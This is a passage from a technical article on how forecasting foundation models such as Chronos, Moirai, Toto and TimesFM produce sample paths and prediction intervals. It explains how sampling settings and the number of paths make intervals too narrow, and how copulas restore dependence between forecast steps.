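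The paths do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can extend all of them at the same time, which is called batching. The steps of one path still have to run in order, because step 5 depends on the value drawn at step 4. Batching therefore leaves H rounds of computation, each handling N inputs per series. It also takes up memory. By default, the forecasting library AutoGluon processes 16 series at a time for the sampled Chronos models and 8 for the largest one, compared with 256 for Chronos-Bolt. With 20 paths each, 16 series make 320 sequences.

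Causal attention allows a second reduction in computation. To process a new token, an attention layer uses two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it has computed for each earlier token. Since earlier tokens don't use information from later ones, appending a draw leaves their keys and values unchanged, and the software can store them. For a decoder-only model with 512 past values and a horizon of 64, recomputing everything at every step means processing 34,784 tokens per path. Storing the keys and values reduces this to 575, and the 512 context tokens can be processed once for all paths. Each new token still has to attend to all the stored ones, so later steps take slightly more computation than early ones. The method also requires m and s to stay fixed, because rescaling would change every past token.

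Even with these savings, speed limited the size of Chronos. Its accuracy improved with each increase up to 710 million parameters, but Ansari and colleagues did not try larger models because they expected them to be too slow for practical use.

Patches reduce the number of passes needed for each path. The original Toto samples 64 steps at a time, so a 256-step path takes 4 passes instead of 256. But it draws the values within a patch independently of each other, a drawback discussed in the section "Why intervals become too narrow in long autoregressive forecasts". Chronos-Bolt, by Ansari and colleagues, uses patches and quantile outputs to forecast 64 steps in one pass without sampling. It runs about 250 times faster than the original Chronos. The speedup is smaller than the drop from 1,280 passes to one, presumably because batching had already made the original faster.

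### Temperature

Software for running language models usually offers settings that change the output distribution before sampling. Developers use them to make text more coherent. At any point in a passage, thousands of words in the vocabulary would be wrong, and although each is improbable, together they are sampled often enough to spoil a long passage. Few readers mind if the text is a little more predictable than the training data. In forecasting, the improbable values are the tails of the distribution, and the prediction intervals are right only if the sample paths include them as often as they should.

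The first setting is the temperature T. The software divides the network's scores by T before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. For a Gaussian density, we get

p(x)^(1/T) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / (2Tσ²))

This is another Gaussian with the same mean and variance Tσ². With T = 0.8, the standard deviation is multiplied by √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and a nominal 90% interval covers about 86% of outcomes at the first step.

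In our autoregressive example, the loss of coverage stays the same at later steps. The variance of every noise term falls to 0.8, so the variance at step 10 falls from 4.62 to 3.70 and coverage is again 86%. This is a special property of linear processes with constant noise variance. In share prices, large moves tend to follow large moves. A low temperature makes the first large move rarer, so fewer paths enter a volatile period, and the later steps lose a larger share of their spread than the first step does.

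Sampling at a temperature T below 1 distorts heavy-tailed distributions more than Gaussian ones. Raising a Student-t density to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives another Student-t, with (ν + 1)/T − 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 3 and T = 0.8, the degrees of freedom rise to 4, which makes the tails lighter, and the centre also narrows. The variance halves, from 3 to 1.5 in squared units of the original scale, and the nominal 90% interval covers 84% of the original distribution.

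As the temperature T approaches zero, each draw becomes the most probable value, which is greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 widens the distribution, so it could crudely correct an overconfident model. The forecaster would have to choose the temperature by checking the coverage of the model's prediction intervals on past data.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p sampling both remove the least probable tokens from the distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p adds tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total reaches p. Both methods require a finite list of possible outputs, such as Chronos's bins, so they don't apply to models with a Gaussian or Student-t head.

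For a smooth distribution with one peak in the middle, the most probable bins are the central ones, so both settings cut off the two tails. With p = 0.9, this removes everything beyond 1.645 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian. A nominal 90% interval at the first step contains 90% of what remains, so it covers only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the original probability. A 99% interval covers 89%. No path can make a single-step jump of more than 1.645 standard deviations, although the true process does so one time in ten.

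When the distribution is skewed, truncation removes values mostly from one side, which also shifts the centre of the forecast. If a shop sells a piano on one day in 20, zero sales has a probability of 0.95, so truncating at p = 0.9 leaves only zero. Every path then predicts no sales for the whole forecast.

### What Chronos's default settings do

Amazon publishes each Chronos model's sampling settings in a configuration file. The Mini model's file, *chronos-t5-mini / chronos_config.json*, sets temperature and top-p to 1.0, which has no effect. It also sets top-k to 50, which limits each draw to the 50 most probable tokens in a vocabulary of 4,096, of which 4,094 are value bins. The larger Base model has the same values, as shown in an update to its files titled *Remove irrelevant stuff from config.json*. The usage example on Amazon's *chronos t5 small* page requests a forecast without setting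 any of these values, so anyone who copies it gets the defaults.

Fifty words are often enough to cover the plausible continuations of a sentence, but 50 adjacent bins cover only about 1.2% of Chronos's range. Neighbouring bins are 30/4,093 ≈ 0.0073 apart in scaled units, so 50 of them span about 0.37s, where s is the mean absolute value of the context.

For the autoregressive process, s is about 1.83 and the 50 bins span 0.67. If the model had learned the bell curve exactly, the draws at step 1 would all lie within 0.34 of the mean. That range contains only 26% of true outcomes, and the nominal 90% interval would cover 24%. The table compares this with the other settings, again assuming that the model has learned the process perfectly:

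| Setting | Variance of one draw | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval at step 1 | Variance at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 90% | 4.62 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.80 | 86% | 3.70 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.62 | 81% | 2.88 |
| Top-k 50, Chronos's bins | 0.04 | 24% | 0.17 |

The setting does more damage when the uncertainty is large relative to the level of the series. For the bakery, s is 100 loaves and the 50 bins cover sales from 82 to 118. The 80% interval shrinks from 74–126 loaves to 86–114 and covers about 51% of days. For a Gaussian forecast, the setting removes less than 5% of the probability only when the standard deviation is below about 9% of s. Forecasts of national electricity demand an hour ahead might stay below that limit, but forecasts of series that fluctuate around zero will usually exceed it by a wide margin.

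These figures overstate the effect on the real model, because they assume smooth probabilities. Gillman and colleagues found that the original Chronos head produces very jagged probabilities that follow noise in the training data. The 50 most probable bins are isolated spikes scattered over a wider range, so the draws spread out more than 50 adjacent bins would allow. How much of the true spread the draws retain depends on the pattern of spikes, which differs between forecasts.

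There is some evidence that the narrowing is visible in practice. Ansari and colleagues forecast pure Gaussian noise with Chronos-T5 Base, using 100 paths and k = 4,096, which keeps every bin. Their 80% interval coincided with the true one. One user who repeated the experiment, apparently with the default settings, got much narrower intervals from the Small, Base and Large models.

The default k of 50 may also have affected published comparisons, if the teams left it in place. Ansari and colleagues found that the probabilistic score got worse with a very large vocabulary. With k fixed at 50, doubling the number of bins halves the range the draws can cover, which would produce the same pattern. Gillman and colleagues' smoother head barely improved the probabilistic score. Top-k sampling removes more probability from a smooth distribution than from a jagged one, so it could have cancelled a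 real improvement. Testing either explanation would only require rerunning the same models with the full vocabulary.

Prediction intervals from a Chronos-T5 model are best computed with k set to 4,096 and the temperature and top-p left at 1, so that the draws follow the distribution the network learned. Separately, drawing only the default 20 paths adds noise to the estimated quantiles, according to a reply in the GitHub discussion *Why does Chronos-Bolt achieve significantly better results and performance compared to Chronos-T5*.

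## Turning sample paths into prediction intervals

Once the loop has produced N sample paths, we can find the interval for any single step by sorting the paths' values at that step. For day five of the bakery's week, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the sorted values give a 90% interval. Most numerical software puts the quantile at level q at position 1 + (N − 1)q in the sorted list and interpolates linearly between neighbours. With 101 paths, the 90% interval runs from the 6th value to the 96th.

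### Why sorting is enough

Sorting the sampled values works for a distribution of any shape. This matters because *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* points out that the distributions at later steps generally fall outside the head's parametric family. Suppose a model with a Gaussian head forecasts a share's daily moves, which have mean zero on both of the next two days. Tomorrow's move has a standard deviation of 1%. The next day's has a standard deviation of 3% if the price rises tomorrow and 1% if it falls, so its distribution as seen from today is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, which is not itself Gaussian.

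Every distribution the head outputs is Gaussian. Seen from today, though, the second day's move is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. That single Gaussian would put the 99% quantile at 5.2%. The true one is 6.2%, and moves above 5.2% happen twice as often as they should. The sorted samples approach the right value without anyone having to know that the distribution is a mixture. (The autoregressive process of the last section is an exception: with linear dependence and Gaussian noise, every later step stays Gaussian.)

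If the head outputs a full distribution, the quantiles for step 1 can be computed directly from the formula or the bins, without sampling. Later steps still require sampled paths, but averaging the N paths' output distributions for step h gives a smoother estimate of the marginal distribution than taking one draw from each. The improvement is large at step 2 and shrinks as differences between paths come to account for most of the spread.

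### The sampling error of a quantile

Let q be the true quantile at level p, and f(q) the density there. The number of samples that fall below q is binomial, so their share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Moving a short distance d along the axis changes the share by about f(q) × d. Dividing by the density therefore turns an error in probability into an error in the value:

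standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N) / f(q)

For the 5% quantile of a standard normal, f(q) is 0.103, so 100 paths give an error of 0.0218 / 0.103 ≈ 0.21 standard deviations. For the bakery, that is about four loaves at each end of the interval. The median's error is 0.13, because samples are denser near the middle. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many paths.

Heavy tails increase the error in estimates of extreme quantiles. At the 1% quantile, the standard error with 100 draws is 0.37 for a standard normal and about 1.7 scale units for a Student-t with ν = 3. The quantile estimate depends on roughly one draw in this case, so the standard error formula is only a rough guide.

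The errors also make the interval's edges jitter from one step to the next. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, suggest smoothing the quantile curves over time. That helps with a slowly changing series, but it would flatten a real Saturday peak.

### Too few paths make the interval too narrow

These errors don't cancel out between intervals that are too wide and intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the model is perfect, so that the real outcome is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. The N sorted samples divide the axis into N + 1 gaps, counting the two open ends, and the outcome is equally likely to land in any of them.

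With 20 paths, the 5% quantile sits at position 1.95, almost exactly at the second-lowest value. The 95% quantile is almost at the second-highest. Between those two values lie 17 of the 21 gaps, so the nominal 90% interval covers about 81% of outcomes. In general, the average coverage is

nominal level × (N − 1)/(N + 1)

This is exact for uniform outcomes and close for others, where interpolating between two samples introduces a small error. The last column of the table gives the number of paths that brings the standard error of each endpoint down to 0.1 standard deviations for a Gaussian:

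| Nominal interval | Coverage, 20 paths | 100 paths | 1,000 paths | Paths for an endpoint error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 78% | 80% | 290 |
| 90% | 81% | 88% | 90% | 450 |
| 98% | 89% | 96% | 98% | 1,400 |
| 99% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 2,400 |

Chronos's default of 20 sample paths lowers the coverage of a 90% interval by nine percentage points, even if the model and its top-k setting introduce no error. A 99% interval from 100 paths misses the true value three times as often as it should.

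When Yao and colleagues raised the number of independent paths from 32 to 1,024 in their tests of PathFM, coverage of the 80% interval rose by 4 percentage points, close to the 4.7 that the formula gives for a perfect model. With 512 paths, the larger PathFM model's 90% interval covered 86.5% of outcomes. The formula accounts for less than half a point of that 3.5-point shortfall, and the rest is model error, which more paths won't fix.

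A different quantile rule removes most of the bias. *An overview of time series point and interval forecasting*, a 2023 paper on traffic forecasts, assigns the i-th sorted value to level i/(N + 1), which matches the gap argument, and recommends this for small samples. The 5% quantile of 20 paths is then at position 1.05, just above the lowest value. NumPy offers this rule as "weibull", but its default is the more biased rule. Average coverage is correct with the new rule, but each interval is still noisy. The rule also needs at least 19 paths for a 90% interval and 199 for a 99% one, because with fewer paths the required quantiles lie outside the sample.

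The number of paths to draw depends on the use. For a median or an 80% interval, 100 to 300 are usually enough. A 90% interval that someone will act on should be based on about 500, and a 98% or 99% interval on 1,500 to 2,500, or more if the tails are heavy. Averages over many forecasts need fewer paths. The 2026 calibration study recomputed its error measures for Moirai, Chronos-T5 and Sundial with 20 to 500 samples, and beyond 100 they changed by at most 0.002. Those measures used only the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so this result does not show that 100 paths are enough for a 99% interval.

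Fewer paths can also be enough if their random numbers are spread evenly over the distribution instead of drawn independently. Yao and colleagues did this with PathFM's starting noise, and forecasts from 32 paths were almost as accurate as those from 256 independent ones. A step-by-step sampler could do the same with its random numbers at step 1, where all paths share one distribution, though the benefit should shrink as the paths diverge. The error formulas above assume independent draws, so they don't apply to these samples.

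### Totals

Per-step intervals could also have come from a model that outputs quantiles directly. Paths become necessary when a question involves several steps at once.

To forecast the week's total, we add up the seven values in each path and sort the N totals. *GluonTS* (2019), which describes a widely used forecasting library, gives retail sales over a period as an example. Adding the daily quantiles instead usually gives the wrong answer. For seven independent days with variance 1, the total has a standard deviation of √7 ≈ 2.65, so its 95% quantile is 1.645 × 2.65 = 4.35 above the mean. Adding the seven daily quantiles gives 7 × 1.645 = 11.5. For the bakery, with its standard deviation of 20 loaves, the bakery would prepare for 930 loaves instead of 787.

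Adding the daily quantiles gives the correct quantile of the total only when all the days rise and fall together. Most series fall between that case and independence. For the autoregressive process with coefficient 0.9, the 95% quantile of the seven-step total is 15.6 above its mean. Treating the steps as independent gives 7.3, and adding the per-step quantiles gives 18.8. Sample paths give the right figure only if the sampler reproduces the dependence between steps. If a model draws the steps within a patch independently and the real steps are positively correlated, its intervals for totals will be too narrow.

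### Thresholds, timing and peaks

Suppose the bakery's oven can make 140 loaves a day, and demand has a 2.3% chance of exceeding that on each day. The chance that demand exceeds it at least once in the week is 15% if the days are independent, but only 2.3% if demand falls at the same quantile every day. More generally, Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, at least two joint distributions give different probabilities for such events. With sample paths, we can estimate the probability as the share of paths that exceed the limit in at least one step.

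Counting paths also lets us estimate when an event will happen. For a machine whose vibration must stay below a safety limit, we record the first step at which each path crosses the limit. The share of paths that have crossed by step k estimates the probability that the machine reaches the limit by then. Paths that never cross should not be dropped, and go into a separate group, "after the horizon". Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that multiplying per-step probabilities as if the steps were independent understates persistence. When high values cluster, a pollution episode lasts longer than we would estimate that way.

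We forecast peaks similarly, by recording the highest value of each path and the day on which it occurs. The daily medians form a flat line at 100 loaves, but if the days are independent, the busiest day of the week sells 127 on average. The medians summarize each day separately, and hardly any path looks like the line they form.

We can also use sample paths to estimate conditional distributions. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the distribution at step 4 given that step 2 exceeds some level. To estimate it, we keep the paths that meet the condition and sort their values at step 4. This can discard most of the paths. If one in twenty meets the condition, only 50 of 1,000 remain.

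Rare events are also hard to estimate from a small number of paths. If an event has probability p, the share of N paths that contain it has a relative error of √((1 − p)/(Np)). With p = 1% and 100 paths, this is about 100%, and more than a third of the time no path contains the event. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 9,900 paths. If none of N paths contains an event, the model's probability for it could still be as high as about 3/N.

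Storage is the main reason not to keep every path. For 10,000 products, 64 steps and 1,000 paths, a retailer would have to store 640 million numbers, against fewer than 6 million for nine quantiles per step. But the distribution of a total can't be calculated from the quantiles for each step, so it makes sense to compute the totals and event probabilities someone might need before deleting the paths.

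### Bands that hold for the whole path

Per-step 90% intervals usually contain the whole future path with less than 90% probability, even though a chart of them looks like a 90% band for the path. If 24 hourly steps are independent, the probability that all 24 intervals hold is 0.9²⁴, or 8%. If the intervals always hold or miss together, it is 90%, and for most series it falls between the two. A similar shortfall occurs outside forecasting. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) studies estimates of how an experiment's effect unfolds over eight steps, and finds that separate 95% intervals contain the full curve only about 63–68% of the time.

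The right kind of interval depends on the decision. An operator who adjusts server capacity every few minutes can use per-step intervals. A dam manager who must fix a week's releases in advance needs a band that contains the actual values on all seven days.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues give a recipe for building such a band from paths:

1. At each step k, compute a centre m_k and a scale s_k from the samples, for example the mean and the standard deviation.
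2. For each path, compute |x_k − m_k| / s_k at every step and keep the largest value, d.
3. Sort the N values of d and take their 90% quantile, c.
4. Draw the band from m_k − c·s_k to m_k + c·s_k.

By construction, about 90% of the sampled paths stay inside the band at every step. For 24 independent Gaussian steps, c is about 2.85, so the band is 73% wider than the per-step intervals, which use 1.645. When steps are strongly correlated, c is smaller. The Bonferroni correction splits the 10% of allowed misses equally among the steps and can be computed without sampled paths. However, it uses 2.87 regardless of the correlation, so its band is wider than necessary for a persistent series.

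Steps 1 to 3 use the same paths to fit the band and to count how many fall inside it, so the band is slightly too narrow for a new path. One remedy is to compute m_k and s_k from one set of paths and c from another. With 100 paths in the second set, setting c to the 91st smallest d gives 91/101 ≈ 90% coverage if the model is right.

The recipe makes the band symmetric, which suits skewed data badly. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) uses an alternative that follows the shape of the samples. It discards the paths with the most extreme values and takes the highest or lowest remaining value at each time as the upper or lower band. This method needs many paths. With 100 paths and 24 independent steps, even the full envelope, with no paths discarded, contains an entire new path only (99/101)²⁴ ≈ 62% of the time. The full envelope needs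 about 460 paths to reach 90%.

Either band describes the model's own distribution. If the model is overconfident, the band will contain 90% of its sampled paths but fewer of the real ones, and only a test on real outcomes can reveal this (see "Measuring whether prediction intervals are calibrated"). A forecaster with enough history can apply the same maximum to past forecast errors instead of sampled deviations. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) does this for four pretrained models over 96 steps. On average over six datasets, the nominal 90% bands contained between 88% and 90% of the complete paths.

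## Forecasting many steps from models that output only quantiles

The methods in the last section all start from sample paths, which most leading models don't produce. TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 output nine quantiles for each future step, at levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. For the bakery's Saturday sales, these quantiles describe the middle 80% of the distribution, but they don't show whether a busy Saturday tends to follow a busy Friday. They also don't give the shape of the tails. If the 0.9 quantile is 126 loaves, sales on the busiest tenth of Saturdays could stop at 130 or reach 300.

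A model that forecasts 64 steps in a single pass needs values for those steps before it can forecast step 65. If it outputs only nine quantiles per step, the sampling loop cannot draw those values directly, because nine quantiles do not fully specify a distribution. Developers either feed some of the quantiles back into the model or train it to forecast the whole horizon at once.

### Median feedback

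Adler and colleagues note that Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0 use the simplest method, appending the median or the mean to the input, which makes the intervals too narrow at the start of each new block.

In the earlier example, x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + ε_t with noise of variance 1, a perfect model that forecasts in blocks of 64 steps and feeds back its medians has an 80% interval that covers only 42% of outcomes at step 65. Median feedback does no harm when the whole horizon fits into one block, and it takes very little compute, since 256 steps need only four passes.

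### Moirai 2.0's expand-and-collapse decoding

Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, rejected median feedback because it discards the uncertainty in the other quantiles. Their model feeds back all nine:

1. Run the model on the context and take the nine quantiles for the next step.
2. Make nine copies of the context and append a different quantile to each.
3. Run the model on every copy. Each run returns nine quantiles, which makes 81 candidate values.
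4. Pool the 81 candidates and take the 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 quantiles of the pool. These nine values are the forecast for that step.
5. Append the new 0.1 quantile to the first copy, the new 0.2 quantile to the second, and so on. Repeat from step 3.

Without the collapse in step 4, the number of candidates would grow to 729 at the third forecast step and 6,561 at the fourth. In practice the model outputs several patches per run, so the procedure moves forward a block at a time. With blocks of 64 time steps, a 256-step forecast takes one run for the first block and nine for each of the other three, or 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 runs.

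The weakness is in step 4, which gives all 81 candidates equal weight. Nine equally weighted deciles approximate a normal distribution poorly. For a standard normal, they are 0, ±0.25, ±0.52, ±0.84 and ±1.28, and their variance is only 0.60 instead of 1, because no value represents the outer tenths of the distribution. The quantiles at levels 1/18, 3/18, …, 17/18, which are the midpoints of nine equally probable slices, have a variance of 0.87, but the model doesn't output them.

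The table below illustrates the loss for the example process in an idealised case. It assumes that the model has learned the process perfectly, outputs one step per run, and uses the usual interpolation rule for the pool's quantiles. The half-width is the distance from the median to either end of the 80% interval.

| Step | True half-width | Half-width, expand and collapse | Coverage, expand and collapse | Coverage, median feedback |
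|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 67% | 66% |
| 3 | 2.01 | 1.33 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.76 | 1.45 | 50% | 45% |

The interval hardly widens because the pool's variance at step 2 is 0.60 × 1.81 = 1.08 instead of 1.81, and each later collapse reduces the spread again.

The method looks much better when the model forecasts in blocks. With 64 steps per run, the first block's quantiles are correct, and only one collapse occurs before step 65. The 80% interval at step 65 covers about 70% of outcomes, compared with 42% for median feedback. The number of steps per run therefore matters as much as the decoding rule.

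The unusual contexts that this method creates may also affect a real network's forecasts. The ninth copy of the bakery's context contains several days in a row at the 0.9 quantile, which looks like a lasting rise in sales. If good and bad days actually occur at random, the network may raise its forecast on that copy and lower it on the first, which could make the pooled interval too wide.

Liu and colleagues tested the decoding on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. Adding it to an otherwise identical model lowered the CRPS (relative to a naive forecast) from 0.553 to 0.533, or about 4%. A new training corpus had lowered the score by 10%. The finished model ranked 4th for short horizons, 6th for medium ones and 8th for long ones, and its developers list long horizons among its limitations.

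### Sampling from interpolated quantiles

We can use the ordinary sampling loop if we first turn the nine quantiles into a full distribution. Adler and colleagues did this by linear interpolation. The software picks a random level u between 0 and 1, interpolates the value at that level, appends it to the context and repeats. For u = 0.83, the value is 30% of the way from the 0.8 quantile to the 0.9 quantile.

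One draw in five falls below 0.1 or above 0.9, where there are no quantiles on both sides to interpolate between. The software could redraw u until it lands between 0.1 and 0.9, repeat the outermost quantile, or assume a shape for the tail. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponential rule, under which each halving of the remaining tail probability moves the quantile outward by the gap between the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles. For the bakery, that gap is 8.8 loaves. The rule puts the 0.95 quantile at 134 loaves and the 0.99 quantile at 155, compared with true values of 133 and 147.

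The choice has a large effect after a few steps. This table again assumes a perfect model of the example process that outputs one step per run:

| Treatment of the outer tenths | Variance of one draw (true value 1) | Coverage of the 80% interval, step 1 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 0.45 | 64% | 61% |
| Repeat the outermost quantile | 0.69 | 80% | 72% |
| Exponential tails | 1.17 | 80% | 83% |

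Repeating the outermost quantile cuts off the tails, and by step 10 this has narrowed the middle of the distribution too. The 80% interval at step 1 is unaffected because it doesn't depend on anything beyond its ends. Exponential tails are slightly too heavy for this Gaussian process and would be too light for many financial series.

If a model outputs blocks, the forecaster must also choose how many of the predicted steps to keep. Adler and colleagues append one random value for every step in the block. With blocks of 64, 100 trajectories of 256 steps take 301 runs if they share the first one. But the quantiles contain no information about dependence within the block, so separate draws give jagged values even when the real series moves smoothly. Keeping only the first step of each block avoids this but takes about 25,500 runs. The section "Why intervals become too narrow in long autoregressive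 forecasts" compares the measured calibration of these decoding methods.

### Predicting the whole horizon in one pass

A model that can forecast the whole horizon in a single pass doesn't need its own forecasts fed back as inputs. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 forecast this way using contiguous patch masking, in which hidden patches stand in for the horizon. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) gives every time step a second input, which is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if the model can see it. During training, it hides random runs of up to 16 patches, or 512 steps.

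To forecast step 300, a masked model is trained on many examples in which the last observation lies 300 steps back, and the pinball loss pushes its quantiles directly toward the true ones at that distance. In the sampling loop, by contrast, the spread at step 300 results from 300 one-step distributions. The masked model's forecasts never enter its context, so an early mistake cannot distort later inputs.

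Khwaja and colleagues replaced patch-by-patch sampling because it was slow and let errors compound. The original Toto needed up to 16 sequential runs for a 1,024-step forecast, while Toto 2.0 needs one. They also dropped the Student-t mixture because it became numerically unstable as they trained larger models. Google Research says it replaced patch-by-patch generation in TimesFM-3 because of delay, accumulating errors and the amount of computation. TimesFM-3 hides the future values of the series it forecasts but leaves known future inputs, such as planned promotions, visible.

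Khwaja and colleagues found that single-pass forecasting was stable only up to about 768 steps on artificial signals that combine slow and fast cycles. For longer horizons they offer block decoding, in which the software forecasts one block, writes its medians into the context, marks them as observed, and moves to the next block. This is median feedback with a much longer block, so the intervals of a 2,000-step forecast from Toto 2.0 in blocks of 768 can suddenly narrow at steps 769 and 1,537.

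With block decoding, the two largest models kept the pattern of such signals over 8,192 steps, while the smallest model's forecasts became flat or noisy. The team scored this test by correlation with the true curve, which doesn't measure interval width. In an announcement also titled *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Woo and colleagues say classical methods still have some advantages over foundation models, including calibrated uncertainty that doesn't degrade as the horizon grows.

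### Restoring dependence with a copula

However good the single-pass quantiles are, the baker who wants an interval for the week's total still needs the joint distribution. Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, makes it possible to add the dependence separately. It states that we can write any joint distribution as

P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, X_H ≤ x_H) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_H(x_H))

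Here F_i(x) is the marginal probability that step i is at most x. The function C, called a copula, is the joint distribution of the levels. For example, it describes how often Friday and Saturday are both in the top tenth of their distributions. The model supplies F₁ to F_H, but the forecaster has to choose C. Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress that the marginals don't determine which copula is right.

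A Gaussian copula takes the dependence from correlated normal variables. Baron and colleagues use a version with a single parameter ρ, in which the correlation between steps i and j is ρ^|i−j|. With ρ = 0.8, neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.8, steps two apart 0.64, and steps ten apart 0.11. The procedure is:

1. Compute ρ as the correlation between the observed series and the same series shifted by one step.
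2. Draw g₁ from a standard normal, then set g_i = ρ g_{i−1} + √(1 − ρ²) e_i for each later step, where e_i is a new standard normal draw.
3. Convert each g_i to a level u_i = Φ(g_i), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal.
4. Read the value at level u_i from the model's quantiles for step i, interpolating between them and extending the tails.

For example, g = 1 corresponds to the level 0.84. That quantile is 120 loaves on a Friday with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and 190 loaves on a Saturday with a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 30. Only the dependence is Gaussian, and the marginals keep whatever shape the model predicted.

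For the bakery's original week, with the same distribution every day, ρ = 0.5 gives an 80% interval of 594 to 806 loaves for the total. This is wider than the interval for independent days (632 to 768) and narrower than the one for perfectly correlated days (521 to 879). Drawing extra paths doesn't require running the model again.

### Copula paths against step-by-step sampling

Baron and colleagues tested the method on three models, TimesFM (decoder-only), Chronos-Bolt Tiny (encoder-decoder) and TiRex (recurrent). They used 16 datasets of mostly economic and business series from four public collections (M1, M3, M4 and Tourism), with horizons of 4 to 48 steps. For every series, they generated 10 paths with the copula and 10 by running the same model one step at a time, feeding each draw back in as input.

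They scored the paths in two ways. CRPS judges each step's marginal distribution. To judge dependence they used the variogram score, which compares how far apart pairs of steps are in the outcome and in the paths:

VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ|^0.5 − E|yᵢ − yⱼ|^0.5 )²

Here x is the outcome, y is a sample path, E is the average over paths, and a lower score is better. Suppose the bakery sells 96 loaves on Monday and 112 on Tuesday. The square root of the difference is 4. If the two days are independent in the sample paths, the average root difference is 4.4 and this pair adds about 0.1 to the score. If every path has the same sales on both days, the average is 0 and the pair adds 16. One pair is weak evidence, since independent days sometimes have equal sales by chance, but the average score over many series is better for paths with the right dependence. An error that shifts all steps by the same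 amount doesn't change the score, so it needs to be used with another score, such as CRPS.

The copula paths had variogram scores about as good as those of step-by-step sampling, or better. Their CRPS was often better too, and on M4's daily series the advantage was clearest at the later of the 14 steps. Since a copula leaves the marginals unchanged, the CRPS gain came from the models' direct forecasts of distant steps, which were better than the ones they reached by sampling. Baron and colleagues attribute this to "snowballing" errors, in which an early bias grows as the model is fed its own output. In one of their plots, the sampled paths for a steadily rising series sometimes stop rising or suddenly grow exponentially, while the copula paths follow the trend.

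The comparison is slightly unfair to sampling because Baron and colleagues took models trained to forecast many steps at once and used them one step at a time. The result may not carry over to a model built for sampling. They also didn't report how often either method's intervals contained the outcome, and ten paths would be too few to measure this.

The copula is faster because it needs only one model evaluation per series, while step-by-step sampling needs roughly 140 for 10 paths of 14 steps. On the daily M4 data, the copula was 3.7 times faster for Chronos-Bolt Tiny, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM. Chronos-Bolt Tiny probably gains least because the model is so small that other parts of the program take most of the time.

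### How far one correlation parameter goes

A single ρ taken from the history describes the dependence between future steps only crudely. One reason is that much of the similarity between neighbouring values in the history comes from their shared past, which is already known at forecast time. In the example process, the lag-one correlation is 0.9, so the copula gives steps 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9, but the true correlation between the forecasts for those steps is 0.67. The error is modest for totals. With correct marginals, the copula puts the 95% quantile of the seven-step total 16.9 above its mean. The true value is 15.6, and treating the steps as independent gives only 7.3.

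A trend can cause a larger error. If sales rise by two loaves every day and the deviations from the trend are independent, a long history still has a lag-one correlation close to 1. The copula would then produce paths that stay high or low for the whole week, even though the model's medians already account for the trend. Subtracting the trend before computing ρ would fix this case.

Yao and colleagues compared this copula with more elaborate ones when they tested PathFM, Amazon's path-generating model. Their path score combines energy scores (the equivalent of CRPS for whole paths), the variogram score, and CRPS for the total, the maximum and the time at which a path first crosses a threshold. It is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last season and 1 for a perfect forecast. The table shows results from 94 tasks with 32 paths each, using the better of two tail rules in every case:

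| Dependence between steps | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| Lockstep | 0.460 | 0.474 |
| One parameter, ρ^\|i−j\| | 0.527 | 0.545 |
| Separate correlation for each gap between steps | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Blocks of past data | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Chain of two-variable copulas (D-vine) | 0.521 | 0.536 |

The one-parameter copula beat every more flexible one, probably because one history rarely contains enough data to estimate many correlations, so the flexible versions fit noise. TimesFM-3 with this copula did not differ significantly from the larger version of PathFM, which scored 0.546. The original Toto, which samples its own paths, scored only 0.246, so step-by-step sampling does not guarantee realistic paths.

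To isolate what the one-parameter copula misses, Yao and colleagues took 128 paths from PathFM and kept every value at every step, but changed which values belonged to the same path. PathFM's own pairing scored 0.552, the copula's 0.532 and random pairing 0.467, so the copula recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the learned dependence. The copula does worst when the history is short. With only 64 past values, PathFM led TimesFM-3 plus copula by 0.032, but with 8,192 the lead was within the margin of error.

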